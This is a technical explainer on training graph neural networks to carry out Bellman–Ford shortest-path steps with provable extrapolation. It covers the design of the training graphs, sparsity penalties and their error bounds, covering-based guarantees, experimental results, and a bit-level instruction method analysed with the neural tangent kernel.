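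The rule in the last row is the hardest to exclude. A network implements it with p = q = r = 1, b = −1 and c = 1. These parameters satisfy all three conditions, since rp = 1, rq = 1 and rb + c = 0. But the first ReLU turns any sum below 1 into 0, and c then raises it to 1. Every node other than a source has a correct value of at least 2 in the eight graphs, so the error appears only at the sources. The proof by Nerem and colleagues uses a path with weight 0 to exclude a negative b. No one-edge path in the set has that weight, but the source can take its place, because its correct value is 0 and the theorem requires accuracy at every node. A researcher who left the source out of the loss because its answer is obvious would fail to exclude this rule.

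The eight paths work for this network because five parameters cannot produce a complicated curve. A larger network could give the right answer at weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 but a wrong one at 5. Larger networks therefore need the sparsity penalty, which Section 4 covers.

### Longer paths for several steps

A network with several layers raises a new difficulty, because one layer can hide a mistake in another. Suppose that the penalty has removed every unnecessary parameter. Nerem and colleagues show that each layer then reduces to two numbers, written here as mₖ and nₖ for layer k:

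hₖ(v) = mₖ × min { hₖ₋₁(u) + nₖ × w(u, v) }

The number nₖ sets how much layer k adds per unit of edge weight, and mₖ rescales the result. Two layers carry out two Bellman–Ford steps if m₁m₂ = 1, n₁ = 1 and m₂n₂ = 1. The first layer's outputs need not be true distances. For example, the first layer can double every distance (m₁ = 2) if the second layer doubles its edge weights (n₂ = 2) and then halves the result (m₂ = 0.5).

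On a one-edge path of weight w that starts at step zero, a two-layer network can use the edge in either layer. The end node receives the smaller of m₁m₂n₁w and m₂n₂w. If one of these equals w, the other can be much larger than w without changing the answer.

A longer path removes this freedom. For K steps, Nerem and colleagues use paths of K + 1 edges that start at step one. The source's neighbour already has its value, and the last node is K edges further on. To arrive in time, a value has to move along one edge in every layer, so each layer must use one particular edge. The first edge has weight a, one later edge has weight b, and the others have weight 0. The weight b is either 0 or 2K + 1, which is 5 for two steps. All the paths for K = 2 have starting values 0, a, β and β:

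| Edge weights | Value at the last node after two layers | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| a, 0, 0 | m₁m₂a | a |
| a, 5, 0 | m₁m₂a + 5m₁m₂n₁ | a + 5 |
| a, 0, 5 | m₁m₂a + 5m₂n₂ | a + 5 |

Changing a shows whether m₁m₂ = 1. A weight of 5 on the second edge should add 5 to the answer, which requires m₁m₂n₁ = 1 and so n₁ = 1. A weight of 5 on the third edge should also add 5, which requires m₂n₂ = 1.

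An error would appear, for example, if the first layer counted every weight three times, with n₁ = 3 and the other numbers equal to 1. On the path with weights 2, 5 and 0, the third node would receive 2 + 15 = 17 in the first layer. The second layer would then pass 17 to the last node, whose correct value is 7.

The first weight, a, takes 2K + 1 values, from 0 to 2K. As with the single-layer network, the formulas hold only if each new value comes from the previous node on the path. In any layer, the next node in line could instead use its own message or one from further along. Neither message depends on a, so the final output would then be the same for every a. With K layers, there are at most K such outputs, and each can be correct for only one value of a. For K = 2, the formulas can therefore fail for at most two of the five values of a when b = 0, and at most two when b = 5. They hold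 for at least three values in each case. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, at least one value of a works in both cases, and comparing the two paths with that value isolates the effect of b.

The weight of 5 also gives the ten paths for a given position of b different correct answers, from 0 to 9. If a network gave the same output for any two of these paths, its errors on them would add up to at least 1.

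### A graph with two rows

The set also contains one graph that is not a path, which Nerem and colleagues call H_K. It has two rows of K + 1 nodes. For K = 2, the rows are v₀, v₁, v₂ and u₀, u₁, u₂, and the source is v₀. Edges along each row have weight 0. Each node is also joined to the nodes in the neighbouring columns of the other row, by edges of weight 1. The two Bellman–Ford steps run as follows:

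| Node | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ | β | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | β | β | 0 |
| u₀ | β | β | 1 |
| u₁ | β | 1 | 1 |
| u₂ | β | β | 1 |

To give v₂ and u₂ different values, the network has to use node values and edge weights together in both layers. Both nodes start at β and have one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1, so a layer that uses only the weights cannot distinguish them. A layer that uses only the neighbours' values cannot do so either, because both nodes have the same neighbours, v₁ and u₁. The nodes differ in which neighbour their weight-0 edge leads to, which is v₁ for v₂ and u₁ for u₂.

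Even a layer that combines values with weights can separate v₂ and u₂ only if v₁ and u₁ already differ. At the start, the two rows differ only in the first column, and each such layer can carry the difference one column further, so two are necessary. If the first layer ignores the weights, it copies the source's 0 to both v₁ and u₁, and the second layer then gives 0 to both v₂ and u₂, although the correct values are 0 and 1.

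The same argument applies for any K, regardless of the network's width or number of extra layers. If fewer than K of a network's layers combine values with weights, its errors on H_K must add up to at least 1. An accurate network therefore needs a minimum number of parameters, and the guarantee in Section 4 depends on that minimum.

H_K is also the only graph in the set with two routes to the same node. For example, the route to node v₂ has a total weight of 0 through v₁ and 2 through u₁. One such graph is enough because min aggregation already selects the route with the lower weight.

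Two short paths complete the core set. One has a single edge of weight 1 and starts at step zero, and its two nodes should end at 0 and 1. It rules out an update function that gives every node the same value in any layer, because the two nodes would then be interchangeable and no later layer could separate them. It also rules out a negative multiplier on edge weights, which would give the end node a value of 0. The other path has edges of weight 1 and 0 and starts at step one. It rules out a zero or negative multiplier on node values, which would make the last node end at 0 instead of 1.

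### Which edges carry the large weight

Nerem and colleagues define the two-step set differently from how they use it in their proof, and the difference affects what the set can detect. In the formal definition, the weight b never appears on the second edge of the path, so for K = 2 the only paths are those with weights a, 0 and b, in that order. The proof also uses the paths with weights a, b and 0.

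The proof needs those paths because without them the network with n₁ = 3 fits the whole core set exactly. On the paths with weights a, 0 and b, the first layer moves the value a across an edge of weight 0, so its multiplier has no effect. On the one-edge path, the first layer gives 3 instead of 1, but the second layer computes the correct value of 1 directly from the source and keeps the smaller value. The same happens on H_K, where u₁ has the value 3 after the first layer and 1 after the second. This network has no more non-zero parameters than the correct one, so the penalty does not exclude it. Yet on a path with weights 1 and 1 that starts at step zero, it gives the last node 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

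He and colleagues, who reused the set-up for their circuit analysis, describe the opposite arrangement, in which b is on the second edge only and takes every whole value from 0 to 5. With this arrangement, the core set would not reveal a fault in the second layer. A network with n₂ = 3 and the other numbers equal to 1 fits the whole core set, because the second layer moves the values across an edge of weight 0.

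In both cases, additional training graphs can close the gap. Nerem and colleagues added four paths of three nodes that start at step zero and four paths of five nodes that start at step two. They did so to give examples of the first and last pairs of steps, and they found that training converged more easily. On a three-node path with weights w₁ and w₂, the last node receives

m₁m₂n₁ × w₁ + m₂n₂ × w₂

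This path has two edges and the network has two layers, so which layer uses which edge is again fixed. Two such paths determine both coefficients unless their weights are in the same ratio. So when the core set omits one position of b, the extra paths help determine the coefficients as well as aid training.

He and colleagues also used four three-node paths from step zero, with random weights, but their paths from step two have four nodes. A five-node path at step two has two unreached nodes, so both layers have to extend the route, but a four-node path has only one. Either layer can supply that node's value, and a smaller result from one layer hides an excess in the other. The four-node paths would therefore miss both n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 3, so the three-node paths have to detect these faults.

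The size of the set also depends on which description is used. With b on either the second or the third edge, the formula in the preprint gives 15 different paths for K = 2, while the version described by He and colleagues gives 30. A researcher who rebuilds the set should list the actual graphs and run the faulty networks on them, because a larger set may still be weaker. The 15 paths can expose a fault in the second layer that the 30 cannot.

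### How few graphs are enough

Wittig and colleagues use a more general theory to choose examples, in which every possible input must lie within some distance r of a training example. If neither the correct function nor the network's function can change too quickly, a network that is accurate on the examples is nearly accurate between them. A term in the loss limits how quickly the network's function changes.

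This approach does not require the researcher to know the network's formula, but it can require many examples. For example, suppose a function takes one number between 0 and 10, and neither the function nor the network's version of it can change by more than 1 per unit of input. Even if the network fits every example exactly, it could be wrong by up to 2r at a distance r from the nearest example. To keep the error below 0.01, r must be below 0.005, which takes about 1,000 evenly spaced examples. If the network's function is known to be a straight line, two examples are enough to determine it, both inside and outside the range.

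For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues give a separate analysis that needs much smaller training sets, with a penalty that gradient descent can minimize directly. The formulas for the simplified network show how small a set could be. Two layers have only three unknown quantities: m₁m₂, m₁m₂n₁ and m₂n₂. Three paths can determine them if each has a single non-zero entry, x, apart from the β at unreached nodes:

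| Position of x | Starting values | Edge weights | Correct values after two steps | Network's value at the last node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | x, β, β | 0, 0 | x, x, x | m₁m₂x |
| First edge | 0, β, β | x, 0 | 0, x, x | m₁m₂n₁x |
| Second edge | 0, β, β | 0, x | 0, 0, x | m₂n₂x |

Each path has as many edges as the network has layers, so a value must again move in every layer. For K steps, the same design has K + 1 paths of K edges each. The path with x in its starting state is the earlier path with weights a, 0 and 0, with the source removed. Its first node can be thought of as one the algorithm has already reached at distance x.

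Whether these paths also determine a constant offset depends on which nodes enter the loss. If the layers add constants c₁ and c₂ to their results, the last node of every path receives an extra m₂c₁ + c₂. If the loss included only the last nodes, the paths would give three equations for four unknowns. For example, all three coefficients could be 0.5 and the offset x/2, and every answer would still be right.

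Including every node in the loss solves this. On the two paths that start at 0, the first node should stay at 0, but the network gives it m₂c₁ + c₂, so this offset must be 0. The path that starts at x cannot provide this check because none of its nodes has a correct value of 0. If the loss has to exclude the first nodes, adding a second value of x would determine the offset instead.

Nerem and colleagues average the loss over the nodes that can be reached from the source, which they define as the nodes whose value is not β. That value must be the correct one after the last step. If a program applied the rule to the starting values, then on a path that starts at 0, β and β it would keep only the source and discard the nodes that test the edge weights. In the two-step sets described here, every node has a real distance by the last step, so the loss can include them all.

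The smaller set also relies more heavily on the simplified formula because all its edge weights are 0 or x. A wider network could replace the weight w with w²/x, which equals 0 at 0 and x at x, and still fit all three paths. Other curves could also fit the larger two-step set, but its weights include 1 as well as 5, which rules out this one. A researcher who uses fewer edge weights in the training set needs a stronger reason to believe that the network's function is a straight line, and that reason has to come from the architecture and the penalty.

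### Marking the source

In all these sets except the path that starts at x, the network can identify the source from the starting values, which are 0 at the source and β or a known distance elsewhere. It needs some such difference because a graph network must give two nodes the same output if exchanging them leaves the graph and its starting values unchanged. Nerem and colleagues use this fact in their proof. For example, if both nodes of a one-edge path of weight 6 started at β, the network would have to give them the same output. The correct answers are 0 for the source and 6 for the other node, so the two errors would add up to at least 6 whatever the network's parameters were.

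Another way to identify the source is to give each node a separate input that is 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere, though the network may not use it as intended. In their two-task experiment, He and colleagues supplied this input along with the usual starting distances. It was meant for the reachability task, but the network's shortcut used the distances instead.

Bellman–Ford does not need the source mark if the starting distances are present. After one step across an edge of weight 0, a second node also has the value 0, so the two can no longer be told apart by value. This does not affect the computed distances, because any node at distance 0 should send the same messages as the source. It would matter in a task where the correct output for the source is different, such as naming the previous node on each shortest route, since the source has no previous node.

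A mark could also let the network learn a different, incorrect rule. If every training graph started at step zero, the marked node would always have the value 0, so a network could treat the mark as a distance of 0 and ignore the node's stored value. The path that starts at x can distinguish this rule from the correct one if its first node is marked. The correct output there is still x, but a network that relies on the mark would output 0.

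The value β can create a similar problem. He et al. set it to 1,000 and require it to exceed the length of any path, while Nerem et al. require it to exceed the sum of all the edge weights. The second requirement is much stricter on large graphs. A complete graph of 200 nodes has 19,900 edges, so with weights averaging 0.5 the sum is close to 10,000, but a path that repeats no nodes has at most 199 edges. If β is always the same number in training, a network with enough parameters could also learn to treat that number as a code for "not yet reached". Changing β between training graphs would distinguish such a network from one that takes the minimum.

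## Choosing the architecture and the penalty so that low loss identifies the step

The eight paths of Section 3 determine the Bellman–Ford step for a network with five parameters, but not for a much larger one. Nerem and colleagues trained a one-layer network with 64 neurons in its message function, which gives it 258 parameters, on four one-edge and four two-edge paths. They trained it once with a sparsity penalty and once without, and both versions reached a training error of 0.002. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the average relative error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

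A wide network can fit the paths and still be wrong between the training values. Let x be the smallest sum of a neighbour's value and its edge weight, which is the correct new value at a node. Four units can compute x, ReLU(x − 4), ReLU(x − 5) and ReLU(x − 6), and the update function can combine them:

new value = x + ReLU(x − 4) − 2 × ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(x − 6)

The last three terms cancel unless x lies between 4 and 6. At x = 5 they add 1, so the network gives 6 instead of 5. The correct values on the eight paths are all even numbers from 0 to 16, so this network fits every node exactly. Extra edge weights in the training set would not solve the problem, because a narrower bump fits between any two of them.

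The bump requires extra parameters. This network has 15 non-zero parameters, while a correct network needs only three: one for the neighbour's value, one for the edge weight and one in the update function. If the loss includes a penalty for each non-zero parameter, the correct network has the lower loss.

### What the architecture supplies

The penalty can do this only because the architecture already contains most of the algorithm. The minimum is built into every layer, so the network does not have to learn from the training graphs to choose the shorter of two routes. Paths, which contain only one route to each node, can therefore make up nearly the whole training set. A network with sum aggregation would have to learn the minimum from examples of competing routes, and the proof would not apply to it.

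The architecture still leaves freedom that the penalty has to remove. The network may have more layers than the algorithm has steps, and its message and update functions may be wide and deep. A node may also hold several numbers between layers. The network takes the minimum over neighbours separately for each number, so a node can combine one number from one neighbour with a second number from another, which Bellman–Ford never does.

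### The penalized loss and its ten parameters

Theorem 2.3 of Nerem and colleagues covers networks of any width that learn K steps. The network has L layers, with L at least K, and each message or update function is itself a feedforward network of m layers. (This m has no connection with the multipliers m₁ and m₂ of Section 3.) The training set has M supervised nodes in total, counted over all its graphs. The loss is:

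loss = (sum of |output − correct value| over the M nodes) / M + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

The last term is an L0 penalty, and η is the charge for each non-zero parameter. The lowest possible loss is η(mL + mK + K). Suppose that a network's loss is within ε of this minimum, where

0 < ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K))

Then, on any graph whose edge weights add up to less than β, the network's output h at every node satisfies

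(1 − Mε)x ≤ h ≤ (1 + Mε)x

where x is the correct value after K steps.

The expression mL + mK + K is the smallest number of non-zero parameters that can carry out the K steps. When m, L and K are all 2, it comes to 10:

| Where the parameters are needed | General number | When m = L = K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Update functions: one in each of the m layers, in all L network layers | mL | 4 |
| Message functions: one in each of the m layers, in K network layers | mK | 4 |
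| One more in each of those message functions, so that it can read both the value and the edge weight | K | 2 |

Ten parameters are enough because, with each set to 1, every message function adds the neighbour's value to the edge weight and every update function passes on the minimum. A spare layer's update function copies the node's old value, which takes m more parameters, so three layers that carry out two steps need 12. The circuit that He and colleagues extracted from their trained network also has ten connections.

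Two of the graphs in Section 3 show why fewer parameters cannot fit the data. The path with one edge of weight 1 rules out constant update functions, so every layer of an update function needs at least one non-zero weight. Fitting H_K requires K message functions that depend on both the value and the edge weight. If either condition fails, two nodes whose correct values differ by 1 receive the same output. Their errors then sum to at least 1, which contributes at least 1/M to the average error.

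The upper limit on η keeps the total penalty on the necessary parameters below 1/(2M), so removing any or all of them would reduce the penalty by less than this error adds to the loss. Each unnecessary parameter adds η, which is greater than ε, to the loss. A network within ε of the minimum must therefore have exactly mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, in the positions listed in the table.

For two steps, the training set in which the large weight is on the second or third edge has 15 four-node paths, the six-node graph H₂, and two paths with two and three nodes. If the loss includes every node, M is 60 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 71. With ten parameters, η must be below 1/(2 × 71 × 10) = 1/1,420, or about 0.0007. If η is 0.0006, the lowest possible loss is 0.006. A trained network with a loss of 0.0061 has ε = 0.0001, so its relative error on any graph is at most 71 × 0.0001 = 0.0071. Where the correct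 distance is 50, its output is between about 49.6 and 50.4.

Adding the four three-node paths and four five-node paths from the experiments raises M to 103 and lowers the limit on η to about 0.0005. With 10,000 supervised nodes, the limit would be 0.000005. For the same ε, a larger training set also gives a weaker bound on the error, because an average over many nodes can hide a large error at one of them.

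### From ten parameters to an error bound

With only ten nonzero parameters, a wide network reduces to a very simple one. None of the ten is a constant term, because constants would add to the count. The weights in the update functions are also never negative. Their inputs are never negative, so a ReLU unit with a negative weight and no constant would always output 0, and the network could not tell nodes apart. The short paths rule out negative weights elsewhere. Every sum is therefore zero or positive, so the ReLUs leave all values unchanged.

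Each layer of an update function now has a single non-zero weight, so the whole function multiplies one number by a constant. If its two weights are 4 and 0.5, it doubles its input. Only one of the numbers a node holds can differ from zero, and the network can no longer combine numbers from different neighbours. The two weights in the first layer of a message function must lead to the same unit, because the next layer takes input from only one. The message is therefore a multiple of the neighbour's value plus a multiple of the edge weight, which is the simplified formula of Section 3. A bump like the one between 4 and 6 is impossible because it needs several units and constant terms.

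A two-layer network of this kind assigns the following length to a route that begins at a node with starting value d and crosses edges of weight w₁ and w₂:

m₁m₂ × d + m₁m₂n₁ × w₁ + m₂n₂ × w₂

All three coefficients should be 1. We can measure them by comparing the outputs of different paths. For example, if two paths differ only in the first weight, which is 2 in one and 3 in the other, the outputs at their last nodes should differ by 1. The errors over all M nodes add up to at most Mε, so the measured difference and the coefficient are each off by at most Mε.

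If every coefficient lies between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε, so does the ratio of every route's computed length to its true length. The ratio of the shortest computed length to the shortest true length therefore lies in the same range. This bound holds for graphs of any size because the argument does not depend on the number of nodes.

Nerem and colleagues derive a bound of 2Mε in their appendix, although their theorem states Mε. The derivation allows each of the two errors in a comparison to be as large as Mε, but both errors are part of a single total that is at most Mε, so the theorem's bound is correct.

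### What the preprint and the published version claim

In the abstract of their March 2025 preprint, Nerem and colleagues wrote that the trained networks "exactly implement" Bellman–Ford and are "guaranteed to extrapolate to arbitrary shortest-path problems". In the 2026 version, they claimed that the network implements K steps and computes K-step distances up to an error proportional to ε. They also described the sparsity penalty as a tool for analysing algorithmic alignment.

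The narrower wording matches what the theorem proved from the start. In the four-node graph of Section 1, a perfect two-step network gives node c the value 6, but c's true distance is 4. To find the true distance, the network has to run again on its own output, as the preprint suggests for longer routes.

Error can compound each time the network runs, so an error per pass that is small enough for short paths can be too large for long ones. With a bound of 0.0071 per pass, three passes allow an error of about 2.1%. A path of 1,000 edges needs 500 passes of a two-step network, and the theorem would then allow an answer about 34 times too large (1.0071⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 34). Keeping the total error near 1% over 500 passes would require Mε to be about 0.00002.

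### A penalty that gradient descent can minimize

Gradient descent cannot minimize an L0 penalty directly. Reducing a parameter from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the number of non-zero parameters unchanged, so the penalty provides no gradient to follow. Nerem and colleagues instead used an L1 penalty in their experiments, which depends on the absolute size of each parameter and so falls steadily as the parameter shrinks. Their theorem does not cover the minimum of the loss with this L1 penalty.

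A small calculation shows why L1 is nevertheless a reasonable substitute. A one-layer network can compute the Bellman–Ford step with one unit, or with two units that each supply half of the answer. If the parameters are scaled to make each penalty as low as possible, the costs are:

| Penalty | One unit | Two units, half each |
|---|---|---|
| L0, the number of non-zero parameters | 3 | 6 |
| L1, the sum of absolute values | 2.83 | 4 |
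| L2, the sum of squares | 2.83 | 2.83 |

L1 favours a single unit, as L0 does, while L2 is indifferent between the two.

L1 also penalizes parameters that the network needs, and with squared errors this makes the outputs slightly too small. If the penalty is 1 per unit of absolute size, reducing every output on the eight paths by 1% would add 0.0076 to the average squared error but lower the penalty by about 0.014. The network with the lowest loss would therefore give distances about 1% too short. Absolute errors avoid this because the same reduction would add 0.062 to the average error, which is more than the drop in the penalty.

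Nerem and colleagues trained with squared error, and their formula for the training loss has no coefficient on the L1 term. But their test error of 0.00008 is far below 1%, so they probably used a coefficient much smaller than 1.

Wittig and colleagues prove a guarantee for a differentiable L1 penalty whose strength depends on the parameter's layer. They train on K + 1 paths, where K is the number of steps. If the loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, the network computes every K-step distance x to within ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 50 could be wrong by at most 0.51. A distance of 0 could be wrong by 0.01, whereas the bound of Nerem and colleagues allows no error there.

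This guarantee applies to fewer networks. The network must have exactly K layers, so the designer cannot add spare ones, and the minimum must produce a single number at each node. This requirement excludes the four-unit network with a bump between 4 and 6 before training begins. Wittig and colleagues imposed both restrictions to simplify the analysis.

The edge weights in the training set and the penalty coefficient also grow exponentially with K. If they doubled with each step, ten steps would multiply them by about a thousand and twenty steps by about a million. Numbers of such different sizes make training difficult. Wittig and colleagues outline ways around these limits. Another option is to train on one or two steps and run the network repeatedly, if the error per pass is small enough.

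### Covering the input space

The guarantees for Bellman–Ford depend on knowing which formula the sparse network computes. In their general theorem, Wittig and colleagues instead use the covering argument introduced in Section 3, where every possible input lies within a distance r of a training example. Three quantities then limit the error at a new input:

- how much the network's output can change over the distance r;
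- the network's error at the nearest training example;
- how much the correct answer can change over the same distance.

The training loss controls the error at the examples, and the algorithm determines how fast the correct answer changes. To limit how fast the network's output changes, Wittig and colleagues use the network's parameters to calculate an upper bound on that rate. For a plain feedforward network, this bound can be the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. If two layers can stretch a difference by factors of at most 2 and 3, the output changes by at most 6 units for each unit of change in the input. The penalty is zero until the bound exceeds a limit chosen for the algorithm, and then rises in proportion to the excess.

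The theorem requires networks that approximate the algorithm closely while keeping this calculated bound under the limit. A network with low actual sensitivity can still exceed the limit, because the product of the factors can be much larger than the sensitivity itself. For ordinary feedforward networks, a useful limit is hard to establish when the network cannot represent the algorithm exactly. Wittig and colleagues point to specially constrained networks that avoid this difficulty.

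A graph network's architecture determines whether a finite training set can cover graphs of all sizes. A minimum depends only on which messages are present, so a node with 3,000 neighbours can be close to one with ten if their neighbours' values and edge weights are similar. With minimum or mean aggregation, a fixed number of layers and a bounded range of values, a finite number of examples can cover every graph.

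An ordinary sum lets the network count neighbours. These counts have no upper limit, and different counts are at least 1 apart, so no finite set of examples comes close to all of them. The theorem therefore does not apply, though this does not prove that learning is impossible. The conference abstract calls the framework's conditions necessary, but the theorem proves only that they are sufficient.

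The general theorem covers algorithms without a set of specially designed paths, such as PageRank, which scores each node by the scores of its neighbours. After K rounds, PageRank's error is at most ξᴷ, where ξ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. If ξ is 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore approximate the final PageRank scores on every graph, whereas K steps of Bellman–Ford give full distances only where the shortest routes have at most K edges.

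The theorem proves that a suitable training set exists, with as many examples as the covering requires, but it usually doesn't specify which graphs to include. To find such a set, the researcher must measure distances between graphs and check that every possible graph is close enough to at least one example. Wittig and colleagues note that this can take a lot of computation. If a distance is zero only when two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes, computing it is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same in that sense.

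The required loss can also be very small. In the one-number example of Section 3, the aim was an error below 0.01 over the range from 0 to 10. If the network does not fit the examples exactly, a researcher could choose r = 0.003, which allows 0.006 for the two changes and leaves 0.004 for the error at an example. Covering the range then takes about 1,670 examples. Because all the error could come from a single example, the average loss must be below 0.004/1,670, or about 0.0000024. The K + 1 paths avoid these requirements because researchers can tell from the structure of Bellman–Ford which quantities to measure.

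### Whether training reaches a low loss

All these theorems prove that a network with a low enough loss computes the right answers, but not that gradient descent will find such a network. Wittig and colleagues state this limitation and leave it to future work. The evidence that training succeeds comes from experiments.

A researcher can still check the condition for each trained network, however it was trained. For the L0 guarantee, this means rounding negligible parameters to zero, counting the rest and measuring the training error again. Rounding is necessary because an eleventh parameter of 0.000001 counts as much as one of size 1. If ten parameters remain and the average error is 0.0001 over 71 nodes, the relative error on any graph is at most 0.0071. A network that fails the check may still be correct, since unnecessary parameters can cancel one another.

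In their main experiment, Nerem and colleagues trained a two-layer network, with 64 units in each message and update function, to learn two Bellman–Ford steps. The first layer passed eight numbers per node to the second. The test set had 200 graphs, including small cycles, complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, and random graphs with an edge probability of 0.5. The final test loss was 0.006 with the L1 penalty and 0.288 without it. The penalized network also came close to the minimum of the L0 loss, and its parameters approached a sparse form of the two steps.

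They then tested larger, sparser random graphs, with an average of five neighbours per node. One pass computes two steps, and three passes compute six. The average relative errors were:

| Passes and penalty | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| One pass, L1 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Three passes, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
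| Three passes, L1 | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

In a single pass, the error does not grow with the size of the graph even without the penalty. This may be because two layers use information from at most two edges away, however large the graph is. A single pass is also a fairly weak test. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with five neighbours each, two steps reach only about 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 nodes. The correct value at the other 97% is still β, so the average error mostly measures whether the network leaves β unchanged.

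The three-pass results are more informative because six steps reach most of the graph. After three passes, the error without the penalty is three to five times as large as after one pass, while the error with the penalty stays between 0.002 and 0.004. The growth that the theorem allows over repeated passes did not appear here, though three passes are too few to show what would happen after hundreds.

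How much the penalty helps also depends on the architecture. When the first layer passed on only one number per node, the two-step errors after a single pass were about 0.030 without the penalty and 0.018 with it. A narrower network has fewer ways to fit the data wrongly, so the penalty has fewer to rule out. But the penalized version had about five times the error of the wider one, so a narrow network is not always easier to train well.

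Repeated passes can reduce the error of an unpenalized network. A two-layer network trained on a single step had an error of about 0.057 after one pass and between 0.007 and 0.010 after three. Errors at unreached nodes could explain the drop, since three steps leave fewer nodes unreached than one step does. The penalized version was more accurate in both cases, with errors of about 0.002 and 0.0014.

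Wittig and colleagues trained two- and three-layer networks on their path instances and tested them on several kinds of graph. The test error did not increase with the number of nodes, but it depended on whether the network could identify the source. The relative error was between 0.82 and 0.99 without a mark on the source and below 0.004 with one.

They also compared their weighted L1 penalty with plain L1 and L2 penalties, using the same coefficient of 0.1 for all three. Each result is the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, meaning three training runs with different random starting parameters:

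| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | 0.0032 ± 0.0002 | 0.0033 ± 0.0002 | 0.0033 ± 0.0002 |
| Plain L1 | 0.0061 ± 0.0010 | 0.0054 ± 0.0010 | 0.0056 ± 0.0009 |
| L2 | 0.0336 ± 0.0503 | 0.0343 ± 0.0510 | 0.0369 ± 0.0557 |

The weighted penalty roughly halves the error of plain L1, although plain L1 already works well. A single coefficient may not suit all three penalties equally, so tuning it separately for each could change the gap.

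For L2, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Two runs with errors near 0.005 and one near 0.09 would produce the figures at 64 nodes. If so, L2 often finds a good network but sometimes fails, even with the same training graphs and architecture. Neither L1 penalty shows such a failure, but three runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of, say, one in ten.

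## Training on single-node instructions instead of whole graphs

The guarantees in Section 4 apply to a network whose loss is already low, but they do not show whether gradient descent will find one. A different approach makes the learning problem so simple that researchers can calculate the outcome of training in advance. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, published in January 2026, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train small networks on a single node's operations, with no graphs in the training data. The trained networks then run together at every node of a graph.

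### The two stages

Each node stores a list of bits. Some hold numbers, such as its current distance and the weights of its edges, and others are flags that control the order of operations. An instruction specifies a small block of bits, the values those bits must have, and the bits to switch on in the node's next list. The blocks do not overlap, and at most one instruction matches a block at a time. All matching instructions act at once. Any bit that none of them switches on becomes 0, so even a value that should stay the same needs an instruction to rewrite it.

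In the first stage, many feedforward networks train on the same instructions, each starting from different random parameters. In the second stage, a graph network uses the average of their outputs, rounded to bits, as its update function.

Part of each node's list is for messages. After every update, a node receives the sum of the message parts of its neighbours and itself. Messages in the same place would corrupt one another, so each node writes only to its own slot. If every node has at most D neighbours, each has at most D + D(D − 1) = D² other nodes within two edges, so D² + 1 slots are enough to separate the messages that reach any one node.

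The networks in Sections 3 and 4 had the minimum built into their aggregation. This network only adds, so its instructions must include the steps for finding the smaller of two distances.

### Comparing two distances bit by bit

In the second step on the four-node graph of Section 1, node a replaces its distance of 5 with 3. In four bits, 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011. The comparison begins at the leftmost bit, and a flag marks the current position. Three of the instructions for a position are:

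| Flag | Bit of current distance | Bit of new distance | Switched on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The flag one position to the right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | "New distance is smaller" |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | "Current distance is smaller" |

Both numbers begin with 0, so the flag moves right to the next bit. There the current distance has a 1 and the new distance has a 0, so the new distance is smaller. Further instructions then replace the current distance with 0011. The flag must also move right when both bits are 1. If all the bits are equal, the node keeps its current distance.

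To turn instructions into training examples, a fixed encoder gives each instruction its own position in the network's input. The position holds 1 if the instruction matches and 0 otherwise. If a block has four instructions, the match in the second row of the table might become 0100, with zeros for every other block. The correct output is the node's next list, which here contains a single 1 at "new distance is smaller". Each instruction becomes one example, and every training input contains exactly one 1.

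At run time, several blocks usually match at once. The paper illustrates this with six instructions split into four blocks, two with two instructions each and two with one each. Each block matches one of its instructions or none, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible inputs, or 35 without the empty one. The training set contains six of these, so the network has to handle the other 29 by combining instructions it has seen only separately.

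### The neural tangent kernel

A theory of very wide networks predicts how training changes their outputs. The wider a network is, the less each parameter has to change for the outputs to reach their correct values. In the limit of infinite width, the parameters hardly move, and the output changes almost linearly with them. The neural tangent kernel, written Θ(x, x′), measures how strongly a training adjustment for input x′ also changes the output for input x. In this limit, the kernel depends on the architecture and the two inputs, but not on the random starting parameters.

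If X stands for the training inputs and Y for their correct outputs, the average prediction of the trained networks at a new input x is

μ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

This is a weighted sum of the training outputs, and a computer can evaluate it without training a network. The encoder makes all the training inputs equally unlike one another, so the sum has only two coefficients, one for instructions that match and one for the rest.

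With six instructions, two of which match, the formula's coefficients give an output of about 0.56 for a bit that a matching instruction switches on and −0.013 for a bit that appears only in one of the other instructions. Counting positive outputs as 1 gives the right answer for both. An output of exactly 0 has to count as 0, as it does in the paper's experiments, although the paper's formal definition of the rounding step turns 0 into 1.

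The small negative coefficient causes two difficulties. First, if many instructions can switch on the same bit, those that don't match can together outweigh the one that does. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues showed this on star graphs, in which a central node has to receive a one-bit message from one of its neighbours. When a separate instruction copied each slot directly to the same bit, the method worked on stars of up to eight nodes but failed on larger ones. When they instead passed the message along a chain of intermediate bits, so that only a few instructions wrote to any one bit, it worked on every star they tested, up to 20 nodes. Adding idle training examples, which never match and have an output of all zeros, also helps. Six of them would shrink the coefficient in the example above from −0.013 to −0.009.

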